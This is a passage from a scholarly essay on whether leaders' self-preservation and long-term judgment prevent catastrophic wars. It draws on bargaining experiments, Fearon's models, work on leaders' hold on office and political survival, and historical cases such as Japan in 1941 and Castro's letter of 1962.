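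The theory was much worse at predicting how often people would fight. Students rejected half of the first offers in the games where it predicted peace. Some of those offers were too low; the average in the second set was 63 cents. But students also rejected about a third of the offers of 70 cents or more. Tingley also tried the game with a class studying game theory. Students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject offers, but the margin of error was large enough that the lecture may have had no effect.

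In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) seem to have found the opposite, because repetition made their players more peaceful. In each of their game's two stages, a rising player offered a declining player a share of ten tokens. If the declining player fought in either stage, the two competed for all 20 tokens and each lost five. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, more than the ten that the rising player could offer in the first stage.

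The experimenters then changed one feature at a time, using students in Nanjing who played 20 games each:

| Version | Prediction | Games with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is only 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player has to keep its promise about the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players exchange messages for two minutes before each game | War | 28.9% |
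| Same two players in the same roles for all 20 games | War | 37.4% |
| War costs nine tokens each | Peace | 26.8% |
| War costs one token each | War | 71.8% |

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they used repetition differently. In Tingley's games, a longer future gave the declining player more rounds in which to be weak. Abbink and colleagues kept each game at two stages and had the same pair play it again. The declining player regained its strength at the start of every game, so it could punish a rising player who had been greedy in the last one. Nations that lose an advantage don't usually regain it so regularly, so Tingley's design is closer to a lasting shift in power. Abbink and colleagues' result shows that a reputation can help if the two sides will meet again with the original balance of power restored.

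The effect of messages is harder for the theory to explain, because nothing forced the players to keep their word. They often used messages to agree on an equal split, either ten tokens followed by none or five in each stage. When the rising player offered five tokens in the first stage, the declining player fought 31 per cent of the time with messages and 66 per cent without them. Accepting five tokens makes sense only if the declining player expects the rising player to be fair later. If governments behave similarly, something besides self-interest may be helping to keep the peace.

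Raising the cost of war to nine tokens almost eliminated preventive wars in the later games, as defenders of nuclear deterrence would expect. But players still fought in many of the early games. Abbink and colleagues also note the uncomfortable implication that governments could most easily raise the cost of war by building more destructive weapons.

### Holding out for better terms

Patient nations can also fail to agree even when they don't fight. Before they can keep a treaty, they have to agree on its terms, and Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that patience makes this harder. In his model, two sides first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat on it. As in the earlier calculations, patience makes cheating less attractive. But it also makes favourable terms more valuable,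 because they will last, and makes a year's delay matter less. Each side therefore has more reason to hold out until the other gives in.

Suppose that one possible treaty gives A the whole of a yearly benefit worth 1, and the other gives it all to B. If the two sides lose c₁ and c₂ a year while they have no treaty, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is

1 ÷ [*r*(c₁ + c₂)] years,

where *r* is the yearly discount rate, which is lower for more patient governments. Fearon's example has costs of 5 a year on each side and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The second row of this table shows his case, and the other rows apply the same formula:

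| Discount rate | Discount factor | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 4 months | 95% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1 year | 63% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 10 years | 10% |

The wish to survive should shorten this delay. If each government counted the risk of living without a treaty as a further loss of 5 a year, the average delay at a 10 per cent discount rate would fall from a year to six months. Fearon's result also depends on limiting the sides to two possible treaties. If they can propose compromises, they may agree immediately, although some models with hidden information still produce long delays. Fearon claims only that patience will sometimes lead to a standoff that harms both sides.

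Fearon's main example is the arms competition of the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for a long time, and both found the competition expensive. If patience were the main requirement for cooperation, they should have worked harder to limit their weapons. Instead, John Foster Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the "Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He regarded American military potential as a source of bargaining power that the United States shouldn't give up without getting much in return. Fearon reads this as a sign that Dulles was holding out because he expected the Soviets to give in first.

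There are other explanations. The Soviet government refused to allow inspectors, so neither side could have checked a broad agreement in 1955. Khrushchev later told an American diplomat that inspectors wouldn't be able to resist spying. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista thinks that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. Fearon replies that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw the race as costly but hoped for better terms later. The memo supports Fearon's reading of Dulles, but it can't show whether the two governments would have agreed if they had been less patient.

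### The attacks on Iran

Recent attacks on Iran raise the question of whether governments fight for the reasons in Fearon's model of preventive war. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, missile forces, commanders and scientists on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. The two countries began a wider war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran had enriched uranium close to the level a bomb requires, but it had no nuclear weapons and denied wanting any. The United States has thousands, and most outside experts believe Israel has some too.

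The Israeli army called its 2025 attack on Iran pre-emptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could build a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months, and was also planning to produce many more missiles. Iran didn't yet have a nuclear weapon to use, so its nuclear programme was a reason for preventive war, not pre-emptive war. Abbink and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Walzer, who defended pre-emptive war as a form of self-defence but thought that a rival's mere ability to attack didn't justify war. Governments therefore have a motive to describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive, so their public statements are weak evidence of their reasons.

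Fearon's distinction between fearing an attack and fearing a worse peace helps to test those reasons. Discussing the 1991 war over Kuwait, he noted that Iraq wouldn't have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia too. The American government was worried about how much leverage Iraq would gain from controlling so much oil. Some Israeli statements about Iran follow the same reasoning. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, imagined a nuclear-armed Iran declaring that an attack on Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon, was an attack on Iran. In the worse peace he described, Israel would be less free to act.

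But Netanyahu's main argument in 2025 was that a nuclear-armed Iran would threaten Israel's survival. In Fearon's model, a stronger Iran would demand concessions but still avoid a war that could destroy it. Israel would have reason to fear an attack only if it doubted that Iran's leaders were rational and put survival first, or if it worried about accidents. The stated aims in 2026 were broader. President Donald Trump spoke of removing imminent threats and preventing Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon, but he also urged Iranians to take over their government. A government might want to replace a rival's leaders because it doesn't trust their promises, or for reasons unrelated to a shift in power.

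The history of negotiations fits a commitment problem better. Fearon observed that a rising nation can sometimes prevent an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Iran did this under a 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers by shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepting inspections. But some of the agreement's main limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By 2025 each side had reason to doubt that the other would keep a new deal. Israel's first attack came two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again.

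Secrecy may also have mattered. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies said they didn't think Iran was building a nuclear weapon, but Israel later said it had evidence of recent steps towards one. Even if Iran had no hidden programme, it would have found that hard to prove.

The argument about catastrophic technology begins with several nations that already have it, so the attacks don't refute it. But they show why the period before a rival acquires the technology can be especially dangerous, since an attack then would bring the attacker much less harm than a later one. In the model, a war also settles the dispute forever, but another war followed the one in June 2025 within nine months. A patient government would have to consider its losses from repeated attacks, and the possibility that each one makes its rival more determined to build a bomb.

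## What if leaders look only a short way ahead?

A few people make a government's decisions, and they may expect to be out of office, in prison or dead in three years. The government may therefore be less patient than a single person with a long future would be. The argument about catastrophic technology also assumes that each government puts its nation's survival first. A leader may care more about staying in power or staying alive, and those aims can favour different policies from the ones that protect the nation. Kant described a similar problem in a ruler who can go to war without giving up his own banquets.

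### The leader's discount factor

The difference matters even if the leader is patient. Suppose he values next year at 0.95 of this one, but cares only about years in which he holds power, and has an 80 per cent chance of keeping it each year. His effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. At that rate, a benefit ten years away keeps about 6 per cent of its value, compared with about 60 per cent at a factor of 0.95.

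A 20 per cent yearly risk of losing office is fairly ordinary. *Peace through Insecurity*, by the political scientists Chiozza and Goemans, covers 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992, with one entry for each calendar year in which a leader held office. The 8,855 entries average just under six per leader. Because most leaders arrive and leave partway through a year, that means roughly five years in power, about what a 20 per cent yearly risk would produce.

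With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a leader whose yearly discount factor is at least 0.5 will keep an agreement if the other side reacts to cheating after one year. The leader's factor of 0.76 is high enough. If detection takes three years, the cube of the factor has to reach 0.5. The cube is 0.86 for a nation with a factor of 0.95 but only 0.44 for the leader, so he cheats on an agreement that is worth keeping for his nation.

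The table shows how secure in office a leader has to be, if his personal discount factor is 0.95:

| Years before the other side reacts | Highest yearly risk of losing power at which he keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 2% |

A fixed term can be worse. If a leader has to leave in three years and his cheating would take three years to discover, the consequences fall entirely on his successor. However patient he is, he then has no selfish reason to comply.

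These figures assume that the leader doesn't care what happens after he leaves. Even slight concern can make a large difference, because there are so many later years. Suppose the leader with a 20 per cent yearly risk gives each year after his departure some fraction of the weight he would give it if he were still in power. With a three-year detection delay, he keeps the agreement if that fraction is at least 3.5 per cent, which a leader who wants historians to think well of him might easily meet. With a ten-year delay, the fraction has to be about 48 per cent.

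Like the reckless dictator, a leader who cheats for these reasons is not a counterexample to the argument, but such leaders may often run real governments.

### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who expects to lose power soon may also have a reason to fight. Suppose his country has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war. Victory would give him a 90 per cent chance of staying in office, and defeat would certainly end his rule. If he fights, his chance of staying is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 per cent. Fighting would therefore hurt a leader who has an 80 per cent chance of staying in office if there is peace, but it would nearly triple the chance of one who has only a 10 per cent chance, even though his country will probably lose.

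Political scientists call this "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed it as a problem of control, because citizens want the head of state to act in their interests but know far less than he does about a foreign intervention. According to Chiozza and Goemans, a leader about to fall takes the gamble because the most he can lose through war is the little time in office he expected to have in peace. The war could harm the nation far more than it harms him.

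Fear of death should make him more cautious, but only if he could survive losing office. Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to him, a safe retirement 0, and death −10. With a 10 per cent chance of staying in office, peace is worth 0.1 and war 0.27, so he fights. If the war also carried a 2 per cent chance of killing him, its value would drop to about 0.07, and he would choose peace. A nuclear-armed opponent could easily create a risk that large.

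Now suppose his enemies at home will kill him if he loses power. Peace gives him a 90 per cent chance of death and is worth −8.9, while war gives him a 73 per cent chance and is worth about −7.0, so his wish to survive now favours war. If defeat also led to a nuclear attack on his country, his calculation wouldn't change, because he already expected to die if defeated.

### What insecure leaders have done

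In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans had already applied this reasoning to leaders who are losing a war. He argued that some governments are repressive enough to make dangerous enemies at home but too weak to control them after a defeat. Their leaders may face exile, prison or death even if they lose only slightly, so they have little to gain from accepting modest losses. Goemans used Germany as an example. In January 1917 its leaders chose unrestricted submarine warfare, although they expected it to bring the United States into the First World War. The Kaiser lost his throne in November 1918 and spent the rest of his life in exile.

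If most insecure leaders behaved this way, countries whose leaders were in danger of losing office would start more international crises. Chiozza and Goemans tested this with the 7,776 entries in their records that had complete information. The United States had two entries for 1953, one for Truman and one for Eisenhower, so they could attribute that year's crisis with Guatemala to Eisenhower, who started it. Because a crisis may also weaken a leader, they estimated the effects in both directions together.

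They found that leaders became less likely to start a crisis as their risk of losing office rose, the opposite of what the gambling theory predicts. A higher risk of a crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office, which counts against the common belief that a foreign threat rallies people behind the government. The results suggest that democracies start fewer crises partly because their leaders are less secure.

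Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson had offered an explanation for this pattern. War puts any leader's career at risk, so leaders prefer to fight when they have enough support to stay in office after a defeat. On this view, insecure leaders tend to avoid war.

But an average over all leaders combines people with very different prospects. How they expect to leave office matters as well as when. A prime minister who loses an election can retire safely, while a dictator who loses a civil war may be killed. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) later built their theory around this distinction, arguing that leaders who expect to leave by regular means, such as elections, have much to lose from conflict and little to gain, whereas the reverse is true of leaders who expect a coup or revolution.

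Leaders' attitudes to force may matter too. *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves* argues that starting a conflict appeals only to leaders who are comfortable using military force, and that hawks and doves should differ most when they are secure in office. Fear of losing power could then restrain a hawk, while a dove would need less restraint.

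This research gives more reason for caution than for alarm about leaders who gamble, but it offers little direct evidence about nuclear war. Most of the crises involved far smaller dangers, and only a few dozen of the 1,505 leaders had nuclear weapons. The records also describe each leader separately, so the analysis couldn't account for the military balance with a particular rival.

### Hitler's orders of March 1945

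Adolf Hitler's last weeks show how far a leader's interests can diverge from his nation's. By mid-March 1945, American troops had crossed the Rhine and Soviet troops were within about 70 kilometres of Berlin. On 19 March Hitler ordered the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies throughout Germany, along with anything else of value the enemy might use.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, had argued that Germans would need these things to survive after the war. According to Speer, Hitler replied that if the war was lost, the people would be lost too, and that there was no need to worry about what they would require for even a primitive existence, because they had proved to be the weaker nation. Hitler killed himself on 30 April.

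Speer had good reason to exaggerate his disagreement with Hitler, but the order survives. It had a military purpose, since wrecking bridges and factories might slow the enemy for a while. A leader who cared about the years after the war would have weighed that delay against the hunger and poverty that would follow, but Hitler gave those years no weight. His contempt for the people he thought had failed him probably mattered as well, so a short horizon can't explain the order by itself.

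Speer was 40 and expected to live in the country that Hitler wanted to wreck. He and many industrialists, officers and local officials obstructed the order, and much of what Hitler wanted to destroy survived. They had days or weeks to do this, whereas officers ordered to launch nuclear missiles may have only minutes.

### How patient are policymakers?

Heads of government rarely take part in experiments, so there is little direct evidence on how much they care about the future. The closest substitute is evidence from people who advise them or negotiate for them. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues compared 509 students at a Californian university with 92 Americans who had worked at a high level in government or business. The second group included former members of Congress and trade negotiators, and averaged 21 years' experience.

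Each person made 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. The more often someone chose the later payment, the more patient they were rated. The policymakers were more patient on average, but the two groups overlapped considerably. In *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, Hafner-Burton stresses how much patience varied among the policymakers, so how far ahead a government looks may depend on who is in charge. She also notes that experienced policymakers tend to be overconfident, which could weaken the foresight that long-term judgment requires.

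The participants then considered an imaginary trade treaty. The more patient students preferred to negotiate with more countries, accepting more complicated talks in return for larger long-term benefits. Patience had no clear effect on whether students or policymakers wanted to join the treaty.

Skill at predicting other people's choices mattered more. The researchers measured it with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Someone who expects the others to pick at random chooses 33. Someone who expects them to choose 33 picks 22. Students who took at least this second step in their reasoning were about 11 percentage points more likely to join the treaty than those who showed no such reasoning. Adding a way to enforce the treaty raised willingness to join by only about 5 points.

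Patience had a clearer effect when policymakers doubted that their own country would comply. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor asked 95 American policymakers how likely they were to sign a trade treaty, then told them there was a 50 per cent chance that the United States would fail to comply. After the warning, the share who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from more than six in ten to fewer than four in ten. Average willingness to sign fell by about 15 percentage points. It fell by 3 points more if the treaty had an enforcement mechanism, a difference that could be due to chance.

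The warning reduced willingness by about 11 points more among the most patient policymakers than among the least patient. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that patient people worry more about lasting damage to their country's reputation, or about other countries refusing to cooperate later. The researchers couldn't assign people to be patient, so some other difference may explain the result. If the suggested explanation is right, patient leaders sign fewer treaties that their countries will break, so the treaties they do sign are more reliable.

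How people choose between two payments a month apart is a poor guide to how they would treat a nation's future. Many students switched to the later payment only when it rose above $110. If that choice reflected how they weigh the future in general, a person who needs 10 per cent more to wait a month would have a yearly discount factor of about 0.32 and would cheat even on an agreement whose breach would come to light within a year. Few people are that short-sighted about everything. A policymaker who is patient with his own money may also favour short-term results in office because he faces an election soon.

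### When short horizons matter less

Nuclear retaliation could reach an attacker within hours, well before most leaders expect to leave office. As in the earlier first-strike calculation, a leader's impatience therefore makes no difference to his choice. But retaliation deters him only if he expects it and has something left to lose, and a dictator facing execution at home may have nothing left to lose.

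Parties, armies and officials usually last longer than leaders and have reasons to restrain them. Suppose a ruling party also has a personal discount factor of 0.95, but only a 5 per cent yearly risk of losing power. Its effective factor is about 0.90, so it would keep an agreement with a detection delay of up to six years, compared with two for the leader with a 20 per cent yearly risk. A party that controls its leader can also replace him. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and one of their complaints was his gamble in sending missiles to Cuba.

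Long-lived institutions can also prolong cheating. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme continued under four successive leaders after the convention came into force, and the first three died before Pasechnik exposed it. Officials whose careers depended on the programme had no reason to end it when a leader died. Even a patient leader can't guarantee that his successor will honour an agreement. The United States, for example, left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran under a new president.

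Short horizons weaken the motive for preventive war, because its main benefit is a stronger position in later years. In the earlier example, a rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A declining nation with a discount factor of 0.95 would accept losses from fighting worth up to 13 years of the whole disputed benefit. A leader with a factor of 0.76 would accept only about 1.9 years' worth. A leader whose yearly risk of losing power was above about 55 per cent wouldn't start the war, however small the losses. This assumes that fighting wouldn't help him stay in power.

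Impatient leaders may also reach agreements faster. Fearon models governments that hold out for better treaty terms. With the same costs of delay as before, the average wait in his model falls from nearly two years to just over four months when the discount factor drops from 0.95 to 0.76. A leader who wants to sign something before an election has less reason to hold out. But his short horizon also gives him less reason to ask whether his country will keep its word, which fits the smaller effect of the warning on impatient policymakers.

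### Agreements that pay off late

Short horizons are therefore most dangerous for agreements that a government can violate for years without detection, and for those that cost something now but bring most of their benefit after the leader has left office. The second kind can fail even if nobody cheats. Suppose two nations could make their nuclear forces safer by each spending 1 a year for four years, after which each would gain 1 a year forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cost is worth about 3.7 today and the benefit 16.3, so the project is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.76, the cost is worth 2.8 and the benefit only 1.4. A leader who counted only his own years in office would refuse. He would also have little reason to reduce a small yearly risk of catastrophe that would fall mostly on later generations.

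Secure retaliation itself requires this kind of investment. In 1956, the United States began Polaris, a programme to put nuclear missiles on submarines. The first armed submarine went on patrol in November 1960, about two months before Eisenhower left office. He couldn't run for a third term, and almost all the benefit came under later presidents, so he evidently cared about more than his own time in power.

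## What if leaders are irrational or value something above survival?

A leader who cares about his country's distant future can still start a ruinous war. He may reason badly, believe something false, or value something above his country's survival. These three problems have different causes and remedies, though people tend to call them all irrational.

### Three ways to fall short

The earlier calculation for a disarming first strike shows how irrationality and valuing something above survival could each affect the decision to strike. If a government values peace at 3 a year, victory at 5 and a failed strike at −100, it should strike only if its chance of success is above 98 per cent.

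A leader who reasons badly might accept all those numbers, put his chance of success at 90 per cent, and strike because that sounds like good odds. A leader with false beliefs might reason correctly but think his chance is 99 per cent when it is really 60. A leader who values something above survival might get both the facts and the reasoning right. If destroying an enemy of his faith is worth 10,000 to him instead of 5, he would strike whenever his chance of success was above about 1 per cent.

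A leader who values honour, faith, ideology or revenge above survival isn't irrational in the strict sense, which covers only bad reasoning. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that people can't work out what to want by reason alone, so it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The distinction matters because better intelligence may correct a leader's false belief, but it won't change the mind of one who already knows the consequences and accepts them.

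Most leaders who fail in these ways lack either self-preservation or long-term judgment, so they don't refute the claim that the two together are sufficient. The exception is a leader with a false belief that was reasonable on the evidence. Long-term judgment means foreseeing consequences reasonably well, not perfectly, so a careful government could have both traits and still attack because a rival deceived it.

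### How much reasoning does nuclear caution need?

According to Kenneth Waltz, it would matter very little if leaders were irrational or valued something above survival. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) argued that states take less care when they expect a war to do them little harm. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected to beat Russia easily, and they blundered into the Crimean War with little information and without deciding what they wanted their threats to achieve. Waltz contrasted this with the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were careful because they could gain little from a war and might lose everything.

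Waltz later debated the point with the political scientist Scott Sagan in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz argued that anyone, political leader or not, can see that nuclear war would be catastrophic. In his view, leaders only need to care about the harm they could suffer, not make intricate calculations, because even the possibility of retaliation is enough to deter them. He accused Western critics of assuming that leaders in poorer countries were less sensible than their own.

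This is a good answer to ordinary mistakes in reasoning. When a failed strike would be disastrous, a leader can get most of the numbers wrong and still see that he should wait. It is a weaker answer to false beliefs, because a leader who is sure that his rival can't retaliate won't expect a catastrophe. And it doesn't apply to a leader who expects the catastrophe and thinks the cause is worth it.

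Sagan objected that leaders rely on large organisations for much of the work of controlling nuclear weapons. These organisations follow fixed routines, tend to accept the first tolerable option, and often pursue their targets while losing sight of the goal behind them. Their parts also compete with one another, so an air force may protect its budget in ways that don't serve the armed forces as a whole or the nation. Senior American naval officers, for example, at first showed little interest in putting ballistic missiles to sea, and a panel of civilian scientists had to press for them.

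Sagan expected military officers to be especially receptive to preventive war. Their training emphasises defeating the enemy over keeping the political consequences acceptable. They prefer offensive plans, which let them choose the time and place, and they see managing the postwar world as the politicians' job. He thought strong civilian control could restrain these tendencies, but that many new nuclear states would lack it. Where a government fears a coup, it may promote officers for loyalty instead of competence and design its defences to protect itself rather than the country.

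Sagan's officers may all be sane, well informed and keen to survive. He doubts instead that "the nation" is a single decision-maker, so it is hard to say whether it meets the two assumptions. A president may put national survival first while the people who carry out his orders have other goals.

The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate, criticised both men. If the only problem were how organisations manage their weapons, better management would prove Waltz right. The reviewer thought the larger problem was how governments would behave towards rivals they expected to be cautious. Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, although Waltz's theory suggests that the new weapons should have made it more careful. In 1962 the American government accepted a confrontation over Cuba even though Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said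 at the outset that it could well lead to general war. Both governments could see the danger and still accepted some risk.

### Do states usually put survival first?

In *How States Think* (2023), the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time. *What Makes a State Rational?* (Gluck, 2023) summarizes their two-part definition. A state has rational goals if survival is its primary aim. It has a rational strategy if its policymakers rely on credible theories of how international politics works and choose a policy through open debate, without lying, coercion or suppression. A policy can therefore be rational even if it ends badly.

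Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that ten decisions other writers had called irrational, including Germany's choice of war in 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, were all rational. They present four other decisions as irrational exceptions. Roberts (2023), a historian, welcomed their book and thought its main claim was common sense.

Gluck is less convinced. He points out that the book shows President Johnson meeting his advisers before the United States escalated the Vietnam War, but includes almost nothing about what they said, so readers can't tell whether it was a real debate. He finds the evidence on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine even weaker, since many senior Russian officials seem to have known nothing about the plan. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) argues that the book also misrepresents its opponents, because psychologists who revise one assumption in a model of decision-making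 aren't rejecting rationality altogether.

The book's most important weakness for the argument about catastrophic technology is how little of it deals with goals. Gluck reports that Mearsheimer and Rosato spend most of it on strategy, partly because most scholars already agree that states put survival first. Step 2 of the argument depends on that claim, so it needs evidence more than any other claim in the book. The book's ten cases were also chosen because they looked irrational, so they can't show how often states in general are rational. And if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about Pearl Harbor, Japan put survival first and debated openly but still chose a war that ended in its defeat and occupation.

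### What failures of deterrence can show

Historians of particular crises have often found leaders thinking much less clearly. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used such cases in a 1989 issue of *World Politics* to criticize the theory of rational deterrence. They argued that leaders often challenge a stronger rival because they feel desperate, not because they see an opportunity. A leader who thinks he can't back down may persuade himself that the other side will, and ignore evidence that it won't. Stein had studied Egypt, which attacked Israel in 1973 despite being militarily weaker. Waltz cites the same war as an attack made for political reasons, with no expectation of military victory.

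Lebow and Stein were responding to the issue's opening article, in which Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal had argued that studies of crises can't show how often deterrence fails. When a threat works, the leader who might have attacked usually does nothing, so historians have little to write about. Suppose that 1,000 leaders are tempted to attack and 950 hold back. If 40 of the 50 who attacked were thinking wishfully, a historian who studied only those 50 might conclude that wishful thinking led to the attacks. But if 760 of the 950 who held back were also thinking wishfully, the rate is 80 per cent in both groups, and wishful thinking made no difference. Achen and Snidal also argued that deterrence theory is about what leaders do, and that leaders can behave as it predicts without consciously calculating anything.

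Their criticism matters a great deal for judging how reliable deterrence is. It matters less for the claim that self-preservation and long-term judgment are sufficient, because even one unusual case could refute that claim. But Lebow and Stein's cases don't refute it, because a leader who ignores the evidence in front of him isn't exercising long-term judgment.

### Biases in experiments and in office

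Experiments avoid the problem of missing cases because researchers can count both the people who choose well and those who don't. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When Tversky and Kahneman described that option to another group as 400 certain deaths, only 22 per cent chose it. The Many Labs project later repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and found a substantial effect, though about half as large as the original.

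Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory explains this pattern. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts them roughly twice as much as an equal gain pleases them. This loss aversion should discourage leaders from gambling for new territory. But people also tend to take risks to escape a sure loss, so a crisis becomes more dangerous if each side thinks it is defending something it already has.

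McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses four other biases that could weaken deterrence:

- Overconfidence means being more certain than accurate. In simulated war games, overconfident players were more likely to attack, and the pattern was stronger among men.
- The planning fallacy is the habit of expecting one's own projects to be quicker and cheaper than similar ones have been. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win in Ukraine in three days.
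- The illusion of validity is excessive trust in a coherent story. People in one study thought a nuclear war that followed a conflict between the Soviet Union and NATO was more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is impossible.
- The prominence effect leads people to put their own side's safety so far above everything else that almost any amount of violence seems justified.

The first two biases produce false beliefs, and the third is an error of reasoning. The prominence effect is different because a leader subject to it ranks his nation's safety first, as step 2 requires. McDermott worries that such a leader will order a catastrophic retaliation without noticing that it may destroy his own country too.

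McDermott thinks these biases are most dangerous in personalist regimes, where one person rules with little institutional restraint. Such leaders choose advisers for loyalty, and the advisers may be too frightened to correct them. The leaders also learn to trust their instincts after long success in gaining power. This is plausible, but McDermott doesn't estimate how large the biases are among heads of government or how much more often personalist leaders act on them.

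She also worries about leaders' goals. Deterrence assumes leaders want to preserve their states and their own lives, but a suicide bomber doesn't, and a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness might not mind if everyone else died too. The checklists and practice sessions she recommends could help an overconfident leader, but they would do little to stop one who wanted the destruction.

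### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan attacked the United States on 7 December 1941, when American industry was about ten times as large as its own. Japan was already fighting a long war in China. In July it had occupied southern Indochina, and the United States had responded with an embargo that cut off 80 per cent of its oil. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) describes three options that Japanese leaders saw: let the economy collapse, give up the empire on the Asian mainland in return for trade, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States.

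Record finds that Japan's leaders saw little chance of winning a long war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had warned in October 1940 that fighting the United States was like fighting the whole world and that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. About two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he predicted a war of several years that would exhaust Japan's resources. But the leaders believed waiting would worsen their position, and they hoped to make the Americans fight so hard for each island that they would settle for less than total victory.

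If those beliefs had been true, an early attack would have made some sense, by the same logic as the preventive wars in Fearon's model. The weakest belief was that the Americans would give up. Japanese leaders thought Americans were soft and divided by class, race and party, and saw themselves as racially and spiritually superior. Yamamoto had told them that the United States would never stop fighting while Japan was ahead, so this wasn't a reasonable mistake given the evidence.

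Record concludes that pride and the threat of economic destruction together dictated Japan's decision to go to war, because no self-respecting Japanese leader could accept the American terms. Whether the leaders ranked something above survival depends on whether we mean the survival of the Japanese people or of their empire. The people could have lived without an empire in China, as they did after 1945. But accepting the American terms would have ended the empire, and many of the leaders saw the empire and the nation as the same thing.

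Prospect theory may explain part of Japan's gamble on war with the United States. *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* (Levi and Whyte, 1997) analysed transcripts of the Japanese leaders' discussions and found them consistent with the theory. *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) argues that war became inevitable because the army had come to believe it could not give up its position in China.

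A rough calculation suggests that "inevitable" is too strong. Suppose that accepting the American terms would have been half as bad for Japan as losing a war, and that winning would have involved no loss. A government that went by the average result would fight if its chance of winning was above 50 per cent. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, that threshold falls to about 36 per cent for leaders who saw every outcome as a loss from the present empire, and rises to about 71 per cent for leaders who compared every outcome with Japan's condition after a defeat, and so saw gains. The reference point makes a large difference, but leaders who saw little chance of winning should still have refused to fight. To choose war, they also had to overestimate their chance of a negotiated peace, or think that giving up the empire was nearly as bad as defeat.

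The way Japan's government worked made war harder to avoid. *Japanese organisational decision making in 1941* (Hatashin, 2012) argues that the leaders didn't really want the war, but that bureaucratic obstacles, including confusion in the chain of command, kept them from halting the movement towards it. Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble* reports the historian Eri Hotta's finding that the structure of decision-making left nobody feeling responsible. This fits Sagan's objection better than it fits Mearsheimer and Rosato's picture of open deliberation.

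False belief did the most damage of the three failures, and pride probably helped keep Japan's leaders from correcting it. There is less evidence of bad reasoning. Waltz could fairly answer that Japan faced no nuclear weapons in 1941 and its leaders could imagine a limited war, so they did not face certain destruction within hours.

American officials, however, were relying on something close to the argument about self-preservation. Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, declared before the attack that no rational Japanese could believe an attack would bring anything but disaster. He was right about the disaster, but Record thinks that trusting in Japan's wish to survive made Washington less careful about the likely effect of the embargo, which provoked Japan instead of restraining it.

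### Castro's message to Khrushchev

Fidel Castro came closer to recommending a nuclear war. In *Fidel Castro's Letter* to Khrushchev, dated 26 October 1962, he expected an American attack on Cuba within 24 to 72 hours, more likely an air strike than an invasion. If the Americans invaded, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them launch the first nuclear strike, and that would be the moment to eliminate the danger forever. He added, "However harsh and terrible the solution, there would be no other."

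Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to strike first. In his reply of 30 October, included with the other letters in Castro and Khrushchev's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he called the proposal wrong and said it would start a thermonuclear world war in which the Soviet Union would suffer greatly and Cuba would burn first. He wrote that Communists struggled against imperialism "not in order to die" but to win.

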